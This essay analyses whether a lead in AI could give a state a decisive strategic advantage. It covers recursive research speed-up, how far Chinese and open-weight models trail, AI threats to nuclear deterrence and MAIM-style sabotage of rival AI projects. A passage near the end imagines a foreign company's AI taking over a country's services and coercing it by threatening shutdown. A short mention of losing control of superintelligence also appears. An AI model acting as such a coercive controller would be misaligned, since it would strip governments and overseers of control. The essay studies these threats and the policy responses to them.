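In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for the leader to achieve "complete world domination". The United States did not have such an advantage after 1991, because even with the strongest armed forces in the world by a wide margin, it could not make North Korea give up its nuclear programme. An ordinary lead like that helps a state win wars and negotiate better terms, but other states can refuse to cooperate and survive. A decisive lead would let its holder defeat everyone who refused, including states with nuclear weapons, so those states would probably have to lose their second-strike capability.

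The size of a lead is separate from how long it lasts. Britain dominated the seas for most of the nineteenth century without being able to dictate to Russia or Prussia. A decisive lead might last only a few weeks, but it could become a lasting advantage if its holder used that time to stop anyone else from catching up.

Bostrom thought the outcome would depend on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If the change took days or weeks, one project would probably finish before the next began. If it took decades, many projects would go through it at the same time. A change lasting months or a few years could produce either result, and most people who now argue about AI and state power expect it to take about that long.

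### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay that made this argument popular in Washington. He extrapolated trends in compute and algorithms and concluded that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the job of an AI researcher. Companies could then run millions of automated researchers and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

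Aschenbrenner compared the military consequences of a lead in superintelligence to the Gulf War of 1991. The coalition's weapons were decades ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed thousands of Iraqi tanks while losing a few dozen of its own. He thought a lead of a year or two in superintelligence, or perhaps only months, could be just as decisive. He urged American companies to protect their secrets from Chinese spies and expected the US government to take charge of superintelligence work by 2027 or 2028.

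Aschenbrenner's technical predictions have held up better than his political ones. AI systems now do a good deal of the research that improves them, though the date he gave for automated researchers has not arrived yet. But the American government has not taken over the leading companies. He also expected secret algorithms to make it much harder for open-weight models to compete, which looks wrong so far, since Chinese companies publish models that are only months behind the best American ones.

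### What recursive improvement does to a six-month lead

Aschenbrenner's argument, like Amodei's, depends on recursive improvement. A simple calculation shows what this would do to a lead.

Suppose that states A and B both advance by one unit of capability a month, and that A is six months, or six units, ahead. At a certain threshold, AI becomes good enough to multiply the speed of research by *s*. A crosses the threshold first and starts to advance by *s* units a month, while B takes another six months to reach it at the old speed. By then, A is 6*s* units past the threshold. From then on both advance at the same speed, so the gap stays at 6*s* units.

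| Speed after the threshold (*s*) | Lag | Final gap | Time to cover that gap at the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no acceleration) | 6 months | 6 units | 6 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 12 units | 1 year |
| 10 | 6 months | 60 units | 5 years |

B is still six months behind A in every row, but six months now brings much more progress. If research keeps accelerating and B follows the same path six months later, the gap in capability grows while the lag stays at six months.

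The lag itself grows only if B improves more slowly than A did at the same stage. Suppose A reaches a speed of 10 units a month but B, which has fewer chips for running experiments, reaches only 5. B crosses the threshold 60 units behind and then falls a further 5 units behind every month. A year later the gap is 120 units and the lag has doubled from six months to twelve. A could also try to slow B down with chip controls or sabotage. The claim that a lead in AI will become permanent therefore requires both recursive improvement and a reason why the follower can't do the same thing a little later.

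### Copying, theft and ceilings

The calculation so far assumes that B learns nothing from A. Suppose instead that *s* is 10 and B can reproduce whatever A had three months earlier, by hiring A's former staff and training its own models on answers from A's models. B then crosses the threshold after three months, and the gap settles at 30 units instead of 60.

Theft can close the gap faster. Four months after A crosses the threshold, A is 40 units above it and B is 2 units below. If B's spies steal the weights of A's best model that day, the 42-unit gap disappears. It would open again if B had fewer chips than A, because the stolen model would have less hardware to run on and fewer experiments to learn from.

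A ceiling on progress would help B even if A kept every secret. Suppose progress stops 30 units above the threshold, perhaps because further gains require physical experiments that nobody can speed up. A reaches this ceiling in three months and is then 33 units ahead. B crosses the threshold three months later, gains the same 30 units in another three months, and catches up nine months after A's breakthrough.

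### How large a gap would matter in war?

Nobody can say how large a lead in AI capability would win a war, because the units used to measure it are invented. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI, unlike temperature in degrees Celsius, has no scale on which each step is the same size. Benchmark scores are related to ability, but equal differences in score may reflect unequal differences in ability. A gap of 60 units might matter as much in war as the gap between biplanes and jets, or it might matter very little.

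A militarily decisive gap would have to be large enough to overcome the other side's defences, including its nuclear forces, and last long enough for the leader to turn research into something usable. Suppose A needs a gap of 20 units to defeat B. In the example with a ceiling, the gap is at least that large for about five and a half months. A could use new cyber tools in that time but could not build a new class of submarine, since American shipyards take more than six years to build a single boat.

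In 1944 Germany had the first jet fighter to see combat and the first long-range ballistic missile, and its enemies had no equivalent to the missile and no defence against it. Germany still lost, because it had too few jets, too little fuel to fly them and too few trained pilots. A lead that exists mostly in weapon designs would be decisive only if AI also made production much faster, or if the decisive weapon were software.

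### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The best public estimate of *s* is based on data from one company, Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On this index, progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

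METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On those figures, AI alone would give an *s* of roughly 1.7, and a six-month lead would become a gap of about ten units. That is a real increase, but far below the 60 units that would make the leader's position look unassailable.

The estimate could be too high or too low. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80 per cent figure largely on trust. Some of the speed-up may have come from a better method that would have worked without automated research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration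 on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

Even a doubling of overall AI progress implies that individual researchers have become much faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's figure. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and experiments need chips. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally and the number of chips is fixed, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour,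 so researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. New ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

In this calculation, a tenfold increase in research labour only doubles progress, which shows how much the supply of chips holds AI research back. But the labour now comes from software that is improving quickly. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details of its analysis of bottlenecks.

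Some algorithmic improvements work well only in large training runs, which could slow the growth of a lead built on better software. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to illustrate this, imagining a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. Part of what looks like better software would then come from more hardware, and that part of the progress would stop if the hardware stopped growing. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

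### Ideas, data and chips

How easily a rival can erase a lead in AI depends partly on what the lead consists of. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth of capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which is less than outsiders had assumed.

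A lead based on ideas is easier to lose than one based on data centres, because an employee who leaves can take the ideas to a rival. A follower with modest hardware could then, in principle, train a frontier model. Kaplan adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies use enormous amounts of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A rival that stole a company's training methods would catch up with the models made using them, but to keep up after that it would need enough chips to develop better methods itself.

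Better data may matter as much as better training methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with different combinations of methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. Their largest runs used about a ten-millionth of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the ratio may be different at the frontier. If it is similar there, a follower could also narrow the gap by buying much of the same data or imitating it with answers collected from the leader's models.

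### How far behind are China and open-weight models?

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so how far they trail the best closed models also roughly measures the gap between China and the United States. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's open-weight model, Ergo, 177 days behind. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. The Mozilla study described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* also found a four-month lag.

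These numbers probably make the followers look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, intentionally or not.

The measurements also leave out companies' unreleased models. Anthropic's best unreleased model in November scored 186.3 on its internal index, while Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, scored 179.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's disclosure of loss curves and unreleased models. That 6.9-point difference is nearly as large as the average 8-point gap that Epoch AI finds between public closed models and open ones. The two indexes may not match exactly, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, but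 the true gap could be almost twice what the public rankings show.

China is also further behind in running models than in designing them. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights helps Moonshot gain users who run the model on other servers, but it doesn't give the Chinese state more automated researchers or spies.

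With a lag of three months and an *s* of 1.9, the gap is a little under six units, about what a six-month lag would have produced before the acceleration. If the lag is really ten months, the gap is 19 units. So the Chinese companies could stay the same number of months behind for years and still fall further behind in what their models can do. They could also speed up, since they have their own models to do research with.

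The AI race has no single leader, since OpenAI appears to be accelerating along with Anthropic. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly they predict text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Kaplan warns against treating loss as a measure of capability, and points out that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's o3 but was the weaker model. Still, if two companies in one country can reach the threshold at about the same time, it's hard to see why a third in another country would stay below it for long.

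### Does power follow invention or adoption?

All of this measures who has the best model, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks is the wrong thing to measure. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies change the balance of power through diffusion, their slow spread through a whole economy, and that the country that gains most is the one that trains enough ordinary engineers to put them to use.

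Ding's opponents can point to Germany's success in dyes, but the United States became the leading industrial power despite lagging in chemistry. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through American manufacturing because the country trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan dominated memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. But computing spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan fell behind.

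Michael Horowitz had made a similar argument about armed forces in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Horowitz compared AI to the combustion engine and expected military advantage to depend on how well armed forces reorganised around AI. The Royal Navy pioneered the aircraft carrier during the First World War but used it mainly to support battleships. The American and Japanese navies built their fleets around carriers and fought the major carrier battles of the Second World War. Horowitz also expected first-mover advantages to be short where the technology comes from commercial companies, since rivals can buy or copy it, and longer where it is purely military.

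Organisations have usually been slow to gain from new technology. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity. At first their owners replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. Productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after they had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the factory floor. Early evidence on AI looks similar. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to payroll records. Chatbot users saved about 3 per cent of their working time, but there was no measurable change in their earnings or hours. Those workers used the models of 2023 and 2024, which were far weaker than today's, but a hospital with a better model would still have to reorganise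 its work to benefit fully.

Ding's theory is a strong argument against expecting a three-month lead in models to make a country richer three months later. It is a weaker argument against Aschenbrenner, because recursive improvement requires only the few companies that understand AI best to adopt it. A cyber command or an intelligence agency can also use a new model without waiting for the wider economy to adopt it. Ding's cases are also all technologies that people had to learn to use, whereas sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of integrating itself into a business. But diffusion matters again once the leader needs factories, as a state that wants to defeat another great power probably does.

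### What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is a good test of what a temporary lead in a revolutionary weapon can do. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons, and the destruction of Hiroshima was widely known.

The United States got very little from Moscow through its nuclear monopoly. James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviet government easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement. Over the next three years, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin. It did withdraw its troops from northern Iran in 1946, but historians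 have found no good evidence for Truman's later claim that an American ultimatum was responsible.

Part of the explanation is that the monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty in 1948, and a crew needed roughly two days to assemble one. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would neither force a surrender nor stop the Soviet army from overrunning much of western Europe.

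The first of these problems would be smaller for AI, because a government with enough chips could run thousands of copies of a new model on the day it finished training. Retaliation would be a bigger problem than in 1949, when Stalin could threaten Paris. America's main rivals, China and Russia, now have nuclear weapons that can reach American cities such as Chicago.

The bomb was also too destructive to be a credible threat in smaller disputes. Few people would have believed that Truman would destroy Moscow over the 1948 communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, and he did not want to start a preventive war. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) found that nuclear-armed states have been no better than others at forcing opponents to make concessions, although their weapons do help deter attack. AI would let a state make smaller threats that it could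 carry out without killing anyone, such as shutting down a port for an afternoon or exposing a minister's bank account. But a government that proves it can break into a rival's power grid also shows the rival's engineers where to look, so each demonstration may use up the advantage it relies on.

Stalin also knew that the American monopoly would end, so he had good reason to concede nothing in the meantime. Soviet spies had given him the design of the plutonium bomb, and he ordered a crash programme in August 1945. A government that is three months behind in AI has even more reason to wait, unless it believes that years' worth of progress can happen in those three months. It might not believe this even if it were true, because a lead in AI is much harder to demonstrate than a bomb.

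## Could AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

Second-strike capability limits how much power a country can gain from a lead in AI. If the United States had far better AI than Russia, it might win most contests over markets, spying and conventional weapons, but it couldn't overthrow the Russian government without risking a nuclear strike on New York. Goldstein and Salib note that people often describe the AI race as one whose winner will "rule the world". The winner would not rule rivals that could still destroy its cities.

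Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, made this case in an interview with the charity 80,000 Hours, published in March 2026. Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is already about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on the issues Russian leaders care about most. He argues that the outcome of a confrontation between nuclear powers depends less on wealth than on which side will run the greater risk of war.

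Nuclear deterrence protects only the nine states with nuclear weapons and any allies they would really go to war for. The leader in AI could bully Brazil or Indonesia without weakening anyone's deterrent. Even nuclear powers are protected only while they can retaliate. To take away that ability, an attacker would have to destroy the other side's submarines and mobile launchers, stop its launch orders or shoot down its missiles, and would probably have to do several of these at once. Silos are easier to target because they don't move, but destroying each one takes almost a direct hit.

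### Finding submarines

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies look for submarines mainly by listening. Only low-frequency sound carries far, the ocean distorts it, and growing merchant traffic adds background noise. Ballistic-missile submarines have become so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in February 2009.

AI might help find submarines by combining signals that are too faint to use alone, such as a submarine's sound, the disturbance its steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field and the wake it leaves on the surface. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation imagines radar satellites searching for wakes in any weather and laser satellites searching for the submarines themselves, down to about 200 metres when the sky is clear. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine, because the satellites would detect it only briefly.

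Drones are the weak point in tracking submarines because they have little battery power and can't easily report what they find from deep water. Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), doubts that drones and fixed sensors could track submarines in real time. Even watching the narrow waters that British and Chinese submarines pass through would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with the AI.

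The defender can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Iskander Rehman, writing for the Modern War Institute, suggests using drones that imitate a submarine's behaviour. Russia can send its submarines under the Arctic ice, where satellites can't see them. Winter-Levy cites a study of these measures and countermeasures by Tom Stefanick, who expects ballistic-missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

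During the Cold War, however, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, according to research by Austin Long and Brendan Green that Winter-Levy also cites. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the submarines were noisy and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The United States could never have destroyed all of them at once, but the Soviet government was slow to adapt, and a government today could also be slow.

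### Finding mobile launchers

China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI is better suited to finding these, because much of the work is image recognition. China has paraded its launchers through Beijing, so anyone can see what they look like. Winter-Levy thinks AI could shrink the area an attacker has to search, and then bombard, by orders of magnitude.

Horowitz explains that even after locating a launcher truck, the attacker has to pass its position to a missile or an aircraft, and the truck may have gone by the time the weapon arrives. The attacker has to do this for every launcher at about the same time. The defender can make this harder, mostly cheaply, with nets over roads, dummy trucks, faster driving and, in a war, weapons that disable satellites.

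In 1991, coalition aircraft flew more than a thousand sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and the US Air Force's survey of the war could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors and software are far better now, but Siberia offers much more cover than Iraq's western desert did.

Bracken (2026), an emeritus professor at Yale, takes the opposite view in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*. He argues that AI combined with hacked phones, drones and space sensors already makes it possible to track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. He illustrates this with American car insurers, which can tell from an app the customer installs how fast they drive, how a visit to the pub affects their driving and whether a teenager has borrowed the car.

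But the driver accepts the app in return for a discount, while a submarine on patrol transmits almost nothing. The comparison works better for the submarine's crew. In January 2025, *Le Monde* used exercise data that sailors had shared on the fitness app Strava to work out when French nuclear submarines had gone on patrol. A departure date is useful to an enemy, but it doesn't reveal the submarine's position in the Atlantic.

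### Disrupting command and communications

An attacker who can't find every weapon might try to stop the order to fire. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a network, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks that AI is unlikely to hack warning systems outright, but that the flaws it finds could help an attacker confuse or delay them.

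Amodei also worries about attacks on warning satellites and influence operations aimed at the people who run nuclear weapons. Blinding the satellites would mainly endanger missiles in silos, which a government might want to launch before enemy warheads arrived. A submarine at sea doesn't need the warning, because it can fire after the warheads land.

An attacker can't rehearse a cyberattack on the real network without risking discovery, and a government that found the malware might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker would therefore have to practise on a model of the network, but the network's details are secret. Nuclear states also use several networks with different software, and some of their bunkers are 700 metres underground.

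AI can also help the defender. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp report that the Pentagon is adding AI to the cybersecurity of its nuclear command network, though it is prioritising other military uses of AI for now. Long, who used to work on strategic stability for the US Joint Staff, suggests in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that AI could find new routes for launch orders after an attack damaged the usual ones. In the same publication, Ankit Panda argues that the programme that vets Americans who work with nuclear weapons will have to cover AI's effects on them, given reports of people whose behaviour changed after they used chatbots. Such vetting would partly address Amodei's fear about influence operations.

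Cutting communications may not prevent retaliation. A British submarine carries a sealed letter for its commander to open if the commander concludes that Britain has been destroyed. The letter may contain the prime minister's instructions. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to make retaliation possible even if its leaders were killed, and Russia has reportedly kept it.

### Shooting down the missiles

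A missile defence has less than 30 minutes to stop a land-based missile flying between Russia or China and the United States. The missile's warhead travels through space at about 20 times the speed of sound, possibly surrounded by decoys. Because there is no air to slow the lighter decoys, they move like the real warhead. AI could help tell them apart, but it would need reliable data on the enemy's decoys, and the enemy can falsify that data by altering its missile tests.

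Decoys are also cheaper than interceptors. Winter-Levy mentions an American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Even against a perfect missile shield, a state could still attack with other weapons, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing that is intended to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean.

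### The survival calculation

Suppose a state has 4 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has a 0.99 chance of destroying each one. Assume the failures are independent, so missing one target does not change the chance of missing another. The chance of destroying all 4 submarines is 0.99<sup>4</sup>, or about 96 per cent. The chance of destroying all 104 targets is 0.99<sup>104</sup>, or about 35 per cent.

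An attacker that hits 99 targets in 100 would therefore still face retaliation about two times in three. It would have to miss no more than about one target in 2,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of destroying all of them.

| Case | Chance that no retaliation gets through |
|---|---|
| 4 submarines | 96% |
| 4 submarines and 100 launchers | 35% |
| 4 submarines and 200 launchers | 13% |
| 4 submarines and 100 launchers, with a defence that stops 9 in 10 of the surviving launchers' missiles | 87% |
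| 4 submarines and 100 launchers, with a cyberattack that has an even chance of blocking every launch order | 68% |
| 4 submarines and 100 launchers that all survive or perish together | 99% |

The missile-defence row assumes that each launcher fires one missile with one warhead, and that a surviving submarine overwhelms the defence. Defences that would be useless against a full Russian attack could be very valuable against the few missiles left after a first strike. This is the best reason to worry about the four methods together, even if each looks inadequate alone.

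Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. If every launcher uses the same radio and the same camouflage, an AI that learns to find one may find them all. In the extreme case in the last row, the attacker succeeds 99 times in 100. In the hundredth case, all 104 targets survive and the attacker suffers the full retaliation, which could happen if one type of decoy fools its AI everywhere. A defender can reduce the risk of a shared weakness by hiding its weapons in several unrelated ways, which is one reason to keep missiles on both submarines and trucks.

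Nobody could know in advance that the figure was 0.99, because no state can test a surprise attack on another's entire arsenal. Lalwani asks us to imagine telling an American president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. A president who acted on that claim would risk losing several cities if it were wrong.

Strategists disagree about how close to perfect a first strike must be. In the example, one target survives on average. Most academic specialists think the prospect of even a few warheads getting through is enough to deter an attacker. Others, including the US government for much of the nuclear age, have held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so it's worth being able to destroy most of an enemy's weapons. If they are right, AI could embolden a leader or frighten a rival well before it made a completely disarming strike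 possible.

### How large would the AI gap have to be?

Lalwani and Winter-Levy conclude that deterrence will probably survive, because an attacker must be nearly certain of stopping every kind of weapon at once, while the defender only has to create doubt, often with measures that require no advanced AI. They make an exception for AI progress so fast that one state gains military advantages before its rival can adapt. The rival might then be vulnerable for a time, and might not know it. Other states would notice if the United States filled the oceans with sensors, but not if it got better at analysing data it already had.

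Pimpale wrote in June 2026 that a large AI gap could endanger deterrence by the mid-2030s. He thinks disarming strikes are physically possible but have been too expensive to be practical. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to outspend its rival ten to one. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the country leading in AI could afford to build more interceptors than its rival built missiles. Pimpale also thinks that accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the deaths from a first strike from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one.

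His numbers don't quite support this. The interceptor in the example becomes a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. Even a tenfold cut looks ambitious on his own evidence, the financial accounts of two American rocket companies. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three.

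The rest would have to come from cheaper production and parts. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, instruments that measure which way a satellite is facing. They can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. Still, going from a ten-to-one ratio to rough parity would be a big change, especially for an attacker that only had to stop the missiles that survived its first strike.

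The argument also requires the rival's costs to stay high. If Chinese AI developers remain three to ten months behind American ones, Chinese missile designers will get cheap engineering only months after their American counterparts. The United States would need years to launch the satellites and interceptors, and the launches would be visible. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons give only temporary protection, and that a state without a comparable AI base will eventually lose its deterrent. That is plausible for North Korea, but China has a comparable AI base.

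Panda suggests in the Federation of American Scientists' publication that armed forces may adopt AI gradually, as they did aviation, which would give the defender time to add decoys and launchers. Pimpale's case would be much stronger if AI research accelerated so sharply that falling a few months behind in AI meant falling a decade behind in military engineering.

### What a government does if it feels vulnerable

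A government can't wait for proof that an enemy could disarm it, because that proof might come only when the enemy attacks. A belief that AI has exposed its submarines can therefore change the government's policy as much when it is false as when it is true.

The safest response is to hide weapons better or build more of them. In the table, adding a second hundred launchers reduces the attacker's chance of success from 35 to 13 per cent. But the attacker may also build more weapons, and may mistake a defensive build-up for preparation to strike first. In 2021, American researchers studying satellite images found about 300 new missile silos under construction in China. Many analysts think China was building them partly because it feared American missile defences and precision weapons, a fear that doesn't depend on AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading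 scholars warned in 2006, and again in 2023, that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending.

Launching on warning is more dangerous because it leaves only minutes to discover a mistake. A government that expects to lose its missiles on the ground may decide to fire them as soon as its sensors report an attack. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction and told his superiors. A government that was less sure its weapons would survive an attack would have more reason to act on such a report.

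Leaders who fear for their command network may also let lower-ranking officers order a launch, or automate part of the decision. Horowitz expects states that trust their second-strike capability to take fewer such risks, and thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system. American safety therefore depends partly on rivals' confidence in their own weapons. If American officials claim that AI will make the oceans transparent, they may provoke some of these reactions even if the technology doesn't find any submarines.

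### Takeover without a moment to retaliate

Amodei also objects to relying on the deterrent even if every submarine stayed hidden. He writes that AI surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without a clear moment when a nuclear response would be appropriate. An attacker might also call the defender's bluff. Amodei isn't sure that a democracy would use nuclear weapons to stop a swarm of drones, even if the swarm had a good chance of conquering it.

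A nuclear threat works best against a definite act, such as an invasion, that is bad enough for the victim's government to risk its own destruction by retaliating. A gradual takeover through AI might involve no such act. A foreign company's AI might first run a country's hospitals and later its banks and tax office, while its chatbots slowly changed what voters believed. Each step would look too small to fight over, but the company could eventually dictate policy by threatening to switch everything off. The United States had thousands of nuclear weapons when Russia interfered in its 2016 election, and it responded with sanctions and the expulsion of 35 diplomats.

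Leaders could try to make their nuclear threats more believable by handing the launch decision to a machine. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make such threats more effective, because the leader could no longer back down at the last minute. But the government would have to choose in advance what triggers a launch, and no sane government would choose a software contract.

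Nuclear weapons can't deter everything, as the objection says, but it doesn't follow that gradual takeover would work. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power and still can't make it do much against its will. He describes the record of sanctions, cyberattacks and information operations against nuclear-armed states as mixed at best.

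North Korea is an unusually hard target, however, because its people can't use the open internet and its economy depends little on foreign software. Britain and France would be easier to influence, since both have open media and many of their companies use American AI. China blocks foreign chatbots and builds its own models, so a gradual American takeover there is hard to imagine. Russia has also restricted foreign platforms. Nuclear weapons would do little to protect a government that had already let a foreign supplier run its ministries, but governments could guard against this by buying from several suppliers or keeping their old systems working. These precautions cost little at the start but become expensive once staff no longer know how to work without the software.

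## Would rival states sabotage each other's AI projects?

A government that fears a rival's lead in AI could try to stop the rival's project rather than wait and rely on its nuclear-armed submarines for deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, centres on this possibility. They expect states to threaten each other's most ambitious AI projects with sabotage, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

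### How MAIM would work

Suppose a government learns that a rival is trying to build superintelligence. If the rival succeeds and keeps control, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it loses control, the AI could threaten every country, including the rival's allies. The government is in danger either way, and promises of good behaviour won't help much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, points out that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

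They argue that the government also has the means to act. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Developers could fix some of these weaknesses, but only with time and money that their competitors would be spending on better models.

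A threatened state would then climb an escalation ladder. It would start with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and as a last resort attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to stop. Hendrycks and his co-authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", the fullest form of recursive improvement, in which a large fleet of AIs does AI research with no human involvement.

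Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states would drift into such a standoff anyway, and much of their proposal aims to make it less dangerous. Governments would tell each other which projects they might attack. Companies would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people. Inspections and checks on the location of chips would help each side tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre only running a chatbot. Hendrycks and Khoja want this arrangement to hold for some years, until states can replace it with something they can verify.

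### Prevention instead of retaliation

MAIM works in almost the opposite way to MAD. MAD depends on each side's weapons surviving an attack so that it can strike back, whereas MAIM depends on each side's AI projects remaining easy to hit so that a rival can strike before they are finished. Quieter submarines therefore make MAD more stable, but better-protected data centres make MAIM less stable, because their owner may be getting ready to race. For this reason, Hendrycks and Khoja advise against protection that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace came from neither side being able to gain by striking first.

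Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ, and cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a closer precedent. It is a poor guide to dealings between great powers, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Israel also faced much weaker states when it attacked an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it.

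### When does racing pay?

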